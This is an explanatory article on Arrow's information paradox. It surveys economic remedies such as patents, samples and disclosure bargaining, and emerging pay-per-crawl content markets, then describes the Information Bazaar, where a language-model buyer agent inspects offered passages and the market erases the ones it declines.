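# Arrow's information paradox and AI buyer agents that inspect information before purchase

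## Arrow's paradox and what information is worth to a buyer

Arrow's information paradox is that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth to her until she has read it, and once she has read it she no longer needs to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem in 1962, in an essay about why a market economy does too little research. Some later writers call it the buyer's inspection paradox.

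The problem affects anyone who sells knowledge without firm legal protection, such as an inventor pitching an unpatented process to a manufacturer. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) proposed a way around it, in which a language model acts as a buyer agent for a person or firm, its principal. The agent inspects an offer by reading all of it, decides whether to buy, and keeps none of the text if it declines. How much this helps depends on exactly what the paradox prevents, and Arrow claimed less than people often attribute to him.

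### Arrow's argument

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that perfect competition does not lead to the right amount of invention, by which he meant the production of knowledge in general. He gave three reasons. Research is risky, and nobody will fully insure it, because insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. The inventor can capture only part of the benefit. Finally, information is indivisible, in that a firm needs to acquire a recipe only once, however much it produces with it.

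Arrow states the paradox in one sentence of a passage on the demand for information: its value "for the purchaser is not known until he has the ...", and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost".

Arrow went on to say that there would be no problem if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information. The buyer could then read first and pay only if she used what she had read. Patents work a little like this, but Arrow expected the law to give only partial protection, because it is hard to separate one item of information from similar ones, productive use tends to reveal the information, and employees take it with them when they change firms. He gave the example of a metal that turns out, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for that reason owes the discoverer something, as does another inventor who hears of it and tests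 chemically related metals, and anyone who profits from what that inventor finds. A patent law that covered all these obligations would be unimaginably complex.

Arrow accepted that information can be sold, and he pointed to newspapers as evidence that people trade it all the time. He claimed that a buyer who cannot inspect information first will choose badly. She might, for instance, judge it by the average value of past information of the same class. If an item is worth more to some buyers than to others, that rule leads people to buy the wrong things, and the information ends up with the wrong people.

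Arrow's answer was that governments and nonprofit bodies should pay for much of the research. This provides for the inventor's income but leaves the problem of judging the information unsolved, or makes it worse. In their handbook survey *Information markets and nonmarkets*, Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021) ask who will then determine whether the information is valuable, and doubt that a government board can do it without a high level of state capacity.

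### What sets information apart from other goods

Information is expensive to produce, and the cost of the first copy is mostly sunk, but further copies cost almost nothing. One person's use of the information also doesn't reduce what is available to others. Bergemann and Ottaviani add that it is hard to exclude people from using it. A buyer can copy the information and compete with the seller by passing it on. As Arrow had already observed, a single sale may therefore be enough to end the seller's monopoly.

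Once information exists, it is efficient to let everyone have it for free, but a producer who expects this has no reason to spend money on the first copy.

A buyer cannot inspect information before paying because she cannot give it back. The buyer of a used car also knows less than the seller, but she can take a test drive and return the keys, and the seller still has a car to sell. *Conditional Recall* (2025) says that a buyer who has inspected information cannot "unknow" it. A post titled *reinforcement learning from market feedback and other uses* describes the problem more generally as an inability to commit reliably to forgetting. This description is helpful because it traces the paradox to the buyer's memory. If she could be relied on to forget, she could inspect information as freely as a car. As long as she can't, the seller has to fear expropriation, which means that she uses what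 he showed her without paying.

Information that is easy to copy can still take a long time to absorb. The essay *Contracting for technological information* gives the example of basic physics, which is in every textbook but takes people years to master. A human who looks quickly at a long technical file may therefore learn little from it. A quick look is riskiest for the seller when the valuable part is short, such as the name of the compound that worked.

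### The value of information as a better decision

Decision theorists define the value of information to a buyer as the payoff she can expect from her best choice with the information, minus the payoff she can expect from her best choice without it. The definition goes back to work in the 1950s and 1960s, and Bergemann and Ottaviani base their account of information markets on it.

Suppose a buyer must pick one of two options, A or B. One pays 100 and the other pays nothing, and the probability that A pays is 0.6. Without information she picks A, for an expected payoff of 60. A seller knows for certain which option pays, and his message is a single letter, A or B.

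| Message | Probability | Payoff if she stays with A | Payoff if she follows the message | Worth of the message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A" | 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| "B" | 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | | 60 | 100 | 40 |

Before she knows the content, the information is worth 40 to her. This is its ex-ante value, the most she should pay without looking. Once she has read the message, it is worth 0 if it is "A", because she does what she would have done anyway, and 100 if it is "B", because it saves her from a choice that would have paid nothing. This is the ex-post value, as judged by someone who has read the information and knows nothing further.

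*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) defines a message's ex-post value by comparing the buyer's new choice with her old one, judging both by what she now knows. A message that confirms her old choice therefore has no ex-post value, even if it makes her much more confident. Subtracting the 60 she expected before reading from the 100 she expects after either message would wrongly value both messages at 40.

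Now suppose the price is 30. If she buys without looking, she gains 10 on average, but she loses 30 six times in ten and gains 70 the other four. She would like to buy only the message "B". The seller would like to tell her that he has the valuable message, but if she believes him, she already knows what it is. A price that only a seller with "B" would ask also reveals the message. So in this example, nobody can describe the worth of the information without disclosing it, which is Arrow's paradox.

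A message's value also depends on the buyer. A second buyer who has reason to think that B pays with probability 0.6 will pick B without a message. The message "B" is therefore worth nothing to her, while "A" is worth 100. No single value would be right for both buyers, which is why Arrow objected to buying by the average.

Sellers are seldom certain, but the same calculation works for a message that is sometimes wrong. If the message is right 80 percent of the time, whichever option pays, a buyer who follows it expects 80, so it is worth 20 to her before she reads it. At 60 percent it is worth nothing, because she does just as well by always picking A. Even after reading an uncertain message, she can't be sure what it is worth. If the 80 percent source says "B", she should believe that B pays with a probability of about 0.73 and value the message at about 45, though following it will either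 gain or lose her 100 compared with picking A.

If inspection is free, the buyer should always want it, so only the seller has a reason to refuse. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that someone who updates her beliefs correctly never expects to lose by learning something, since she can always stay with her old choice. This result applies to one person facing one decision. Bergemann and Ottaviani note that information everyone receives can do harm, for instance by making it impossible for people to insure one another.

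### Knowing the question without the answer

In *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, Leppälä (2013) argues that economists have misunderstood the paradox. A seller can usually say what information is about without giving it away. The description discloses the content only in odd cases, such as a string of binary digits that can be described only by reciting it. Leppälä argues that if no one could value an answer before hearing it, no one could sensibly ask a question.

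On Leppälä's account, the buyer can know the information's relevance in advance, meaning what it would be worth to her to know the fact. She is unsure whether the seller knows the fact (his capability) and whether he would disclose it honestly (his reliability). The most she will pay is the product of relevance, capability and reliability. In the example above, the relevance is 40. If there is an even chance that the seller knows which option pays, he is certain to be honest, and she gets nothing of use when he does not know, she will pay up to 20.

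Leppälä takes the paradox to mean that there is no demand at all for undisclosed information, but Arrow wrote only that the buyer decides on poor criteria. Leppälä's point about questions is still a good one. The buyer in the example worked out the figure of 40 without seeing the message because she knew which question it answered.

Often the buyer does not even know which question an offer answers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh treat this as a further layer of ignorance. A buyer who knows the question can average over the possible answers, but one who doesn't must also guess what kinds of things sellers are likely to be offering and average over those too, which comes close to Arrow's rule of going by the class. Leppälä accepts that business ideas and screenplays can be hard to describe without giving away the central idea, and regards them as special cases. The problem seems more ordinary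 for written documents. The offer's metadata (a title and an author) shows what a report is about, but the buyer still can't tell whether it contains anything that would change her mind.

Even where Leppälä is right, and the buyer knows the question and trusts the seller completely, 40 is still a weighted average of 0 for a message that doesn't help her and 100 for one that does. She pays the same price whichever message she gets.

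### Where the name comes from

According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, Arrow introduced the problem and Marshall Van Alstyne, a researcher on information systems, named it the "buyer's inspection paradox" in a 1999 conference paper. Arrow did not use that phrase himself. His argument often appears under the date 1972 because papers cite a reprint of his essay, Arrow (1972), as Sudhir and Tran-Thanh and Rahaman and colleagues do.

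The credit to Van Alstyne is at least roughly right. His slides for the paper, *A Proposal for Valuing Information and Instrumental Goods*, contain the phrase "inspection paradox", without "buyer's" and in quotation marks, so he may have taken it from someone else. He suggested that websites selling information could avoid the problem by offering samples or versions with limited functions. The paper itself, Van Alstyne (1999), *Valuing Information & Instrumental Goods*, mostly extends the same definition of value, the payoff from the best decision with the information minus the payoff from the best decision without it, from facts to instructions, so that it also covers software, blueprints and production methods.

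The study by Rahaman and colleagues appeared under two titles in 2024. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite the conference version, *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*. Both versions rest on the idea that a language model, unlike a person, can be made to forget what it has read.

### What a language model keeps of what it reads

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on a lot of text. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's question, any accompanying documents, and what the model has written so far.

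An instance is one run of the model, with its own context window. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once. They have the same weights but share no memory, so a document in one instance's window is absent from the other windows. Reading a document doesn't change the weights, which only change through training. A model trained on a text may later reproduce it, and Rahaman and colleagues mention publishers' alarm at models that have absorbed paid-for material through training.

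When an instance ends, the model keeps nothing the instance read. The text may still survive in whatever the instance wrote, in the operator's logs, or in a memory feature that saves notes and adds them to later context windows. A seller who lets an instance read his document has to worry about those copies and about whether anyone will later train a model on them.

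## How information is sold when the buyer may not look first

A seller who can't rely on the buyer to forget what she has seen can either hide the content and ask her to buy it unseen, or show it to her and hope that she pays. People have long sold information anyway, with the help of patents, contracts, samples and reputations. Each of these reduces the drawbacks of one of the two choices but also has drawbacks itself.

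### If the seller hides the content

A buyer who cannot tell good information from bad will offer a price based on the average quality, as Arrow expected. Sellers whose information is better than average may refuse that price and leave, which lowers the average quality of what remains. George Akerlof described this process, called adverse selection, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars, whose faults the owner knows and the buyer doesn't.

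Suppose three sellers each have one report. The reports are worth 30, 20 and 10 to the buyer, who knows these values but not which seller has which report. No seller will accept less than 80 percent of his report's value to her, so the minimum prices are 24, 16 and 8.

| Worth of the reports on offer | Average, and so the most she will pay | Who refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30, 20 and 10 | 20 | The seller of the 30 report, who wants 24 |
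| 20 and 10 | 15 | The seller of the 20 report, who wants 16 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody, since the last seller wants only 8 |

The buyer gets the worst report at a fair price. All three sales would have benefited both sides, because she values each report at more than its seller's minimum. Together they would have produced a gain of 12, but the one sale that goes ahead produces 2.

Whether the market collapses depends on the lowest prices the sellers will accept. If they would accept 60 percent of what their reports are worth to the buyer, they would want at least 18, 12 and 6, and a price of 20 would keep all of them in the market. The seller of the best report would still get only 20 for something worth 30 to the buyer, which gives him little reason to write another one as good.

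A car owner who refuses a low offer still has a car to drive. A seller of information has less reason to refuse, because another copy of a report costs almost nothing to make. He may still hold out if he uses the information himself or fears that the buyer will pass it on to his other customers. Otherwise, the harm comes later, when low prices may discourage him from paying for more research. Part of the loss from adverse selection in information is therefore research that nobody does, which can make the loss hard to see.

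### If the seller shows the content

A seller who shows the content risks having it taken without payment. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors work out their longitude. According to the paper, the officials in charge of a large public reward kept changing the conditions after he revealed his design, and he needed forty years and the intervention of King George III to collect. Harrison was seeking a prize rather than making an ordinary sale, but like any seller who has disclosed everything, he couldn't threaten to take the design back.

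A buyer can also take information without meaning to. An engineer who has seen someone else's design can't set it aside when she goes back to her own, and she may sincerely believe she would have thought of it anyway. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the inventor foresees that the buyer will take whatever he shows her, so he discloses nothing and there is no sale.

### Patents and non-disclosure agreements

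A patent lets an inventor show his invention safely, at least in principle, because nobody may use it without his permission. In return he has to publish it, and publication helps competitors design around the patent, as *Conditional Recall* points out. Patents also cover only inventions, so nobody can patent a sales forecast or the fact that a compound failed in a trial. Copyright protects the wording of a news story but not the facts, so a buyer who wants only the facts can take them without paying.

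Under a non-disclosure agreement, the buyer promises not to use the information or pass it on without permission. But she has to sign before she sees it, so she may be promising not to use something she already knows or her own staff are close to discovering. She then risks a lawsuit over her own work. Stephenson and colleagues compare this to the risk of overpaying, since she accepts a possible liability in exchange for a disclosure that may be worth little. She therefore faces Arrow's paradox when she signs rather than when she pays. Venture capital investors, who hear many similar pitches, commonly refuse to sign these agreements.

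Both remedies also rely on the courts. The seller has to notice the misuse, collect evidence and prove that it harmed him. Stephenson and colleagues observe that he would in principle have to monitor every possible use of what he disclosed. Stricter enforcement would help him but would also punish more innocent people. Stephenson and colleagues cite the example of patent trolls, firms that make money by threatening others with patent suits and discourage innovation in the process.

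A seller can also avoid disclosure and rely on trade secret law, which protects information that its owner takes care to keep confidential. This suits a manufacturer who uses a secret process in his own factory. It is less useful to someone who needs a partner, because he has to tell the partner the secret.

### Samples and reputation

A sample lets the buyer judge the rest of the information by the part she has seen. This works well for a database of a million similar records, because a hundred records picked at random give her a fair idea of how many are wrong, and the seller gives away almost nothing. It works badly for a report whose value lies in a single finding. If the sample includes the finding, she no longer needs the rest, and if it doesn't, she can judge little besides the quality of the writing.

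Metadata reveals even less, but sellers usually write it themselves and can overstate what the text offers. If anything keeps them honest, it is the prospect of selling to the same people again.

The strength of that incentive depends on how often he expects to sell and how easily buyers can catch him. Suppose he earns 5 on an honest report and 12 on a worthless one, because the worthless one costs him less to produce. Once buyers catch him, he never sells again. Let *p* be the probability that he makes another sale after this one if he hasn't been caught. An honest seller can expect to earn 5/(1 − *p*) in total. If buyers always catch a worthless report, honesty earns him at least as much as cheating when this total is 12 or more, so *p* must be at least about 0.58. If they catch only half of the worthless reports, *p* must be at least about 0.74. If they never find out, as may happen with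 a forecast about the distant future, he will cheat however often he expects to sell.

Reputation can restrain buyers as well. Writers will soon stop pitching good plots to a film studio known for stealing them. But a new seller has no reputation to lose, and he can't earn one until somebody buys from him.

A seller's reputation is also based on his overall record, but the buyer wants to know about a particular item. However much she trusts him, she still pays a price based on the average quality of what he sells.

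### Disclosing first and bargaining afterwards

One remedy turns the ease of copying to the seller's advantage. *Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) models an inventor with little money whose invention is valuable, easy to imitate and without legal protection. He can negotiate a contract before revealing the invention, with payment that depends on the outcome, or he can reveal it first and negotiate afterwards. Anton and Yao find that an inventor who reveals first can expect a sizable share of the invention's market value, even though the buyer already knows everything about it when they negotiate.

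An inventor who has already shown a buyer his invention can still get her to pay because he can tell her rival about it. Suppose the invention earns a profit of 100 if only one firm uses it, but competition reduces this to 30 each if two firms do. The buyer has read it and can use it without paying. But if she pays nothing, the inventor can go to her rival, and her profit falls from 100 to 30, so his silence is worth up to 70 to her. The rival would never pay him more than 30, since that is all the rival can earn from a shared invention. A payment of 50, for example, leaves both the buyer and the inventor better off than if he told the rival.

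The payment has to depend on the rival staying out of the market, or the inventor could take the 50 and then sell to the rival as well. The threat also has to be believable, which it is if he loses nothing by carrying it out.

This arrangement lets the buyer inspect the invention before she pays. If it is worthless, the threat to tell a rival is empty and she owes nothing. Few other remedies allow this. But the arrangement works only if the information is worth more to her when others lack it. Someone who reads a medical report to choose a treatment doesn't mind if other patients read it too, so the seller gains no leverage by threatening to share it. Arrow also wanted useful knowledge to spread, but here the inventor is paid to withhold it.

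Anton and Yao returned to the problem in *The Sale of Ideas* (2002), where the seller discloses only part of what he knows. The buyer can use that part for free, but it signals how good the remainder is, and she pays for the remainder. They found that the seller's own wealth matters a great deal. Only a seller with money can credibly promise to compensate the buyer if the remainder disappoints. The method also works only for information that can be divided into parts. An inventor with a long manufacturing process can explain a few of its steps, but a seller whose whole message is "B" has no part to disclose.

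### How often the paradox prevents a sale

In one field study, cited by Stephenson and colleagues, Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009) examined which of about 1,600 start-ups received money from established corporations. A corporation in the same industry as a start-up can often do the most with the start-up's invention, but is also best placed to copy it. Corporations were less likely to invest in start-ups in their own industry if the law protected inventions poorly there, and more likely to if it protected them well.

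The study wasn't an experiment, and industries with strong patents differ from others in many ways, including how much capital a start-up needs. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if founders feared imitation, and it is harder to explain by corporations preferring or avoiding businesses they already understand. It shows that the fear of copying affects who deals with whom, but we can't infer from it how many inventions went unfunded, since a founder who avoids one investor may find another.

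In *When to Sell Your Idea*, Luo (2014) studied the market for original film ideas in Hollywood, where protection is weaker. A writer can pitch a storyline or sell a finished script, which copyright protects much better. Luo found that experienced writers were more likely to sell pitches, while newcomers tended to sell finished scripts. She argues that buyers are unwilling to meet unproven writers to hear early ideas, so these writers have to develop their ideas fully or drop them. A newcomer may therefore spend months writing a script for an idea that a studio could have rejected after a short pitch.

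Such deals can also be evidence that the paradox is weaker than economists think, as the legal scholar Michael Burstein argued in *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* (2012). He rejected the view that people can trade information only if the law gives them property rights in it. Information can usually be divided, so a seller can disclose it in stages and hold back the know-how that makes it useful. Contracts and trade customs provide much of the remaining protection. Start-up founders, for instance, explain their plans to investors who won't sign non-disclosure agreements, and still raise money.

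Burstein is right that the paradox doesn't stop trade in information, and Arrow had made the same point about newspapers. But completed deals don't show how many others failed. Founders are also better protected than most sellers of information, because they are selling their future work along with the idea, and an investor who took the idea would have to do without the founder. A stranger selling one finished document doesn't have that protection.

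Boldrin and Levine, economists critical of patents, make the broader claim that some innovations, and possibly most, would appear without legal protection. This may well be true, but it concerns whether people would innovate. An inventor who profits by using his own invention never has to show it to a buyer, so we can learn little about Arrow's problem from his success.

### Selling web pages to AI agents

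The older remedies take time and trust, and sales of web pages to AI companies often involve too little money to justify either. These companies collect pages with crawlers, programs that request one page after another. An agent also fetches pages while it works on a user's question.

Publishers used to let search engines read their pages for free because the search engines sent them visitors. AI summaries have weakened this exchange. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time. People who saw no summary did so 15 percent of the time, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*, which also reports that Google called the study's method flawed.

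Large publishers can still negotiate. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a guide by Prebid, an advertising-technology organisation, which describes direct deals worth up to $50 million a year, mostly with the largest groups, and prices as low as $0.001 a page for others. Sales at a tenth of a cent need an automatic process because they are too small to justify the lawyers and months of talks that a $50 million contract does.

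Cloudflare, whose network handles more than 20 percent of the web, launched pay per crawl as a private beta in July 2025. As Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains, when a crawler requests a page, it first gets a price and the status code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price, the server sends the page and Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator. A crawler can also state a maximum price in its first request and get the page immediately if the page's price is no higher. The example price in Cloudflare's developer instructions, *Crawl pages*, is one cent.

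An agent that uses this system can't read a page before paying for it. It knows only the address, the price and whatever it has learned elsewhere, and Cloudflare describes no way to return a useless page. At launch a publisher could set only one price for the whole site, so an agent would pay as much for contact details as for a long investigation. Like the average price in the example of the three reports, this single price gives a publisher a reason to keep its best work out of the scheme. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has since let publishers put their own pricing and licensing instructions in the 402 response. This gives the agent more metadata but still doesn't let it inspect the text.

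Crawlers may even pay for pages they already have, because they can't be sure a page is new until they fetch it again. Conroy estimates that more than half of the requests from well-behaved crawlers are for pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare is therefore testing signals to notify search companies when a page has changed. This is a good use of metadata, because a crawler can skip a page it has already read if it knows nothing has changed, and the signal reveals none of the page's content.

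**x402** is an open protocol that lets a program pay for a page or an online service with digital currency. Payment comes before content, as in pay per crawl. In the version documented by Polygon, a blockchain network, the server requests payment, the client sends a signed authorisation, a third party checks it and transfers the money, and the server then sends the content. The agent needs no account with the seller. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, imagine a local newspaper that licenses single articles to agents as they read them. Each agent spends from a budget set by its user.

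According to Coinbase's *How it works*, a seller can also have the buyer authorise a maximum charge and then bill only for what the buyer used. A seller could perhaps use this to charge nothing for an article that an agent reads and rejects. But the agent would already have the article, and a payment protocol can't erase it from the agent's memory. IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a separate draft for payments with the 402 code, also has the buyer pay before receiving the content. It even allows a server to verify the payment and then refuse access because of another policy.

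Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard machine-readable format for stating how programs may use a publisher's content and what that use costs. Its developers launched it in September 2025 and released version 1.0 that December, according to Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025). RSL Collective's *What is RSL* lists possible terms including free use, pay per crawl and pay per inference, which means payment when a model uses the content to produce an answer.

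Under RSL, the publisher's choice of licence determines whether an agent can read a page before paying for it. If payment is per crawl, the agent pays even for pages it turns out not to want. With payment per inference, it could read a page, leave it out of the answer and owe nothing, but the publisher would have to trust the AI company to report which pages it used and not to use the rest for anything else.

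The group behind RSL is now also selling access collectively (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to sign up, for its AI search engine Scout. It pays one blanket fee, linked to revenue, and publishers are paid according to how Yahoo uses their content. With a blanket fee, Yahoo doesn't have to judge each page before buying it. Adverse selection could still affect the pool, since publishers with the most valuable content may do better negotiating alone. Dividing the money by use should reduce that risk, because publishers with useful pages get more than the average.

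Microsoft announced the **Publisher Content Marketplace** in February 2026, with publishers such as the Associated Press and Condé Nast. In *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), Microsoft promises to pay publishers according to the value their content delivers. Publishers set the terms, and AI companies choose content to license for particular uses. According to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026), the marketplace pays for citations in AI products, starting with Microsoft's assistant Copilot, whereas other deals for such content typically pay upfront.

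Microsoft does not describe a step in which an agent reads an item in full before deciding whether to license it. Its pricing was still unsettled when Nikhil Kolar, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, was interviewed for Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*. Kolar said that sometimes a user only wants to know a score, while for an important decision a particular source may have no substitute and be worth much more. But he also wanted prices to be consistent enough for buyers to know what they will pay. These aims are in tension because payment for demonstrated value follows each item's ex-post value, while a price known in advance is closer to its ex-ante value.

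Other companies are also moving towards payment after use. Google has been expanding a "pay-per-value" scheme (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). In July 2026 Cloudflare announced experiments with two search companies, Ceramic and You.com, because crawling is "a crude measure of value", as Conroy puts it. Ceramic pays a publisher when its content appears in search results. You.com lets agents buy a specific piece of premium content when they need it, without an upfront commitment.

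Payment by use comes close to the property right in use that Arrow had in mind, but so far it depends on a standing agreement with a company that the publisher trusts to count uses. An agent without such an agreement has to pay before reading. None of the four systems, as their operators describe them, lets an agent read the whole text and then decline to buy it, paying nothing and giving up its copy.

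A citation is also only a rough measure of a page's worth. A page that just confirms what a model has found elsewhere may appear at the top of an answer. If another page leads the model to drop a false claim, the answer gets much better but contains nothing to cite that page for.

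## How a language-model buyer inspects, buys and erases

People have proposed copied minds and memory-blocking drugs as ways to make a buyer forget information she decides not to buy. Rahaman and colleagues instead used a language model as the buyer and tested the idea in a simulated marketplace they built, the Information Bazaar.

### Copied minds and memory-blocking drugs

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagined an economy run by ems, computer emulations of particular human brains. A copy of an em has the same memories and habits as the original, and Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies that end after a short task. Two ems could each put a copy into a "safe" that returns only one bit, such as yes or no. One em could then show the other that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know". Police officers could similarly send copies to search private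 information and report only violations of the law.

In his blog post *Bits Of Secrets*, Hanson imagines a man who wants a friend to stay away from a party because her ex will be there. He would rather she didn't learn that the ex is in town, so a computer copies both their minds into an isolated box, where his copy explains the reason to hers. Her copy answers yes or no, the computer erases the box, and the two originals learn only the answer.

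Hanson noticed that if the box also reported how long the conversation took, her copy could use the timing to leak more of the secret, so he proposed running every box for a standard period. The man's copy might also threaten hers instead of persuading it, so Hanson suggested adding an independent judge who could declare the result void.

The closest of these ideas to Arrow's problem comes from *When trust is not enough*, a post by Arenamontanus on the forum of the science-fiction role-playing game Eclipse Phase. In it, someone wants to sell an idea for a show to a group of buyers. The seller fears that they will steal the idea, and the buyers don't want him to know how much they would pay. They all send copies of themselves into a closed simulation run by a trusted third party, after agreeing what information can leave it, such as the highest bid and who made it. The copies then talk freely,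 and the computer destroys itself when they finish, which protects both the seller's secrets and the buyers'.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested a version for humans in a comment on his LessWrong post *Some Experiments I'd Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic* (johnswentworth, 2024). The post, which is mainly about psychological tests, discusses drugs that block the formation of long-term memories. As he understood it, someone who takes one can still think about a problem for a few minutes and recall everything she knew before, but will later remember nothing of the episode. He wrote that a buyer could take such a drug, hear the seller's secret and record a message telling her later self whether to accept the deal.

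Wentworth guessed that this had little immediate practical value. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, who later wrote with Tran-Thanh about recursive information markets, replied that it was extremely valuable and "solves IP rights entirely".

Wentworth was right about the drug. Other commenters warned that benzodiazepines, the class he had in mind, are addictive and dangerous when taken with alcohol or opioids. They also doubted that someone who had taken enough to forget a conversation could judge a deal well. One pointed out that people who can't form new memories still get better at some skills with practice, so a drug that blocks one kind of memory may leave others intact.

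Pallavi Sudhir's claim is too strong even for a perfect drug, such as the imaginary pill that *Conditional Recall* analyses. Forgetting protects the seller from a buyer who declines, but one who accepts keeps the information and can copy or resell it, which is much of what intellectual property law tries to prevent.

Later in 2024, people on LessWrong connected Wentworth's comment with the Information Bazaar, and one of them recalled that Hanson had described the same idea using ems. Rahaman and colleagues cite neither Wentworth nor Hanson. A language model needs no drug to forget, and forgetting later doesn't impair its judgement while it inspects the information. But the buyer has good reason to accept an em copy's verdict as her own because the copy has all her knowledge and tastes, while a language model has only what she gives it, which in the Information Bazaar is a question and a budget.

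### From a question to a set of offers

The goods in the Information Bazaar are passages from 725 research papers about language models, most of them from 2023. Each passage's metadata consists of its paper and section titles. Rahaman and colleagues treat the institutions of a paper's first and last authors as the owners of its passages, and each owner has a seller agent. Owners of the same passage can each offer it at their own price.

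Prices depend on how often other researchers cite the paper's first author. They average about 10 credits, with a maximum of about 100. These prices may reflect the author's standing, but they are a poor guide to whether a passage answers a particular question.

Rahaman and colleagues also had a language model write the questions, each to fit a passage that contained a satisfactory answer. After several rounds of filtering, they kept the best 110. Every question should therefore have at least one passage in the market worth reading.

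A purchase begins when a principal gives her buyer agent a question and a budget. The agent posts a tender, with the question and the most it may spend, on a bulletin board that seller agents can read. Publishing that limit would be unwise in a real market, because sellers could raise their prices to match it, but it does no harm in the simulation, where sellers can't change their prices in response to demand.

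Each seller agent then searches its owner's passages. It starts with a keyword search, which favours passages that share unusual words with the question. Next it compares meanings, using a model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. Because a short question doesn't look much like a passage that answers it, the agent has a language model invent an answer, which may be wrong. It then scores each passage's relevance by how closely the passage resembles the invented answer. The agent drops passages that score below a threshold and sends the best of the others to the buyer agent as offers, up to a limit set by the market.

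Each offer contains the entire passage, its price and its relevance score. The seller agent can reveal the passage before anyone agrees to pay only because the market erases the passage from the buyer agent's memory if the agent doesn't buy it.

### Choosing what to buy

The buyer agent first removes duplicates and keeps the 50 offers with the highest relevance scores. It passes these to a reranker, a small language model that reads a question and a passage together and scores how well they match. Reranking is more accurate than comparing embeddings but takes more computing, so it makes sense only for a shortlist. The three best passages go to the main language model, which sees the question, the passages, their prices and the remaining budget. It answers "Buy" or "Pass" for each passage, so it can buy all, some or none of them.

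This procedure takes little computation because the large model reads only three passages, but it ignores price until the last step. A passage ranked fourth never reaches the large model, even if it is nearly as good as the third and costs a tenth as much. The shortlist of 50 also depends on scores that the sellers calculate. In the simulation, all sellers use the same method, but in a real market they would be tempted to inflate their scores. The reranker would catch some of this when it read the passages.

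Reading the three passages side by side helps the model judge what each would add. If two of them make the same point, the second is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first. The model has to decide whether a passage's ex-post value is higher than its price without putting a figure on that value.

Rahaman and colleagues can also switch inspection off to measure its effect. The agent then skips the reranker, and the model decides from the titles and prices. Inspection in the Information Bazaar therefore changes both which passages reach the model and the information it gets about them.

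### Debate prompting

Rahaman and colleagues found that the models' purchases depended heavily on the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. They got the best results with a technique they call debate prompting, in which the model writes an argument between two characters who care about different things and finishes with a verdict.

For purchases, the characters are Bobby and Michael, who work for a company that acquires information. Bobby wants to know as much as possible in order to give the best answer to the question, while Michael wants to avoid wasting money. Michael's surname in the prompt is Burry, presumably after the investor who bet against the American housing market.

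A more common technique is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Rahaman and colleagues argue that this commits the model to whatever it has written so far. In a debate, the second character can object to what the first has just said, which lets the model reconsider. Newer models are trained to check their own reasoning, so they may need debate less.

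The idea is plausible, but the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting doesn't isolate it. Only the debate prompt includes the advice that if two pieces of information offer the same insight, Michael would choose the cheaper one. One of the main tests offered the models two rephrased versions of the same passage at different prices, so this advice nearly gives away the correct answer. Debate prompting helped the weaker models in such tests, but some of the improvement may be due to the hint. A fairer test would put the same sentence in both prompts.

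The characters also don't keep to their roles very well. In an example from Rahaman and colleagues, the question is about what happens when a prompt differs from the model's training text. Bobby, who is supposed to care about quality, first recommends the first passage because it is the cheapest. Michael, who is supposed to care about money, objects that it is dense and doesn't directly answer the question. They consider a more expensive passage with more direct evidence, but Michael doubts that its findings apply, since they concern one model and one language. In the end they buy only the first passage, for the leads it offers. The choice is defensible, but the exchange reads more like one person thinking aloud than two people arguing. One model writes both parts, so if it misunderstands a passage, both characters probably will too.

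### Payment and erasure

When the model buys a passage, the seller receives the price. The buyer agent stores the passage and may show it only to its principal. The agent immediately loses all information from the offers it declined.

Rahaman and colleagues assume that their simulated market, the Information Bazaar, acts as a regulator and controls buyer agents so that they can't expropriate the sellers. The program running the model can erase a passage by leaving it out of later prompts and deleting the stored copy, so erasure doesn't depend on the model's output or the buyer's promise.

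Enforcing erasure is easy when one program runs the buyers, the sellers and the market. Enforcement would be harder if the buyer ran the agent on her own computer, because she could save every passage before the agent declined it. A real market would need a trusted operator or some way for sellers to verify the erasure.

The market also has to erase the debates, because they repeat parts of the passages. In the printed example, Bobby mentions that the second passage links a model's performance to the source of its training text, and then he and Michael decide not to buy the passage. Anyone who kept the record of their discussion would have that finding for free.

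### Follow-up questions

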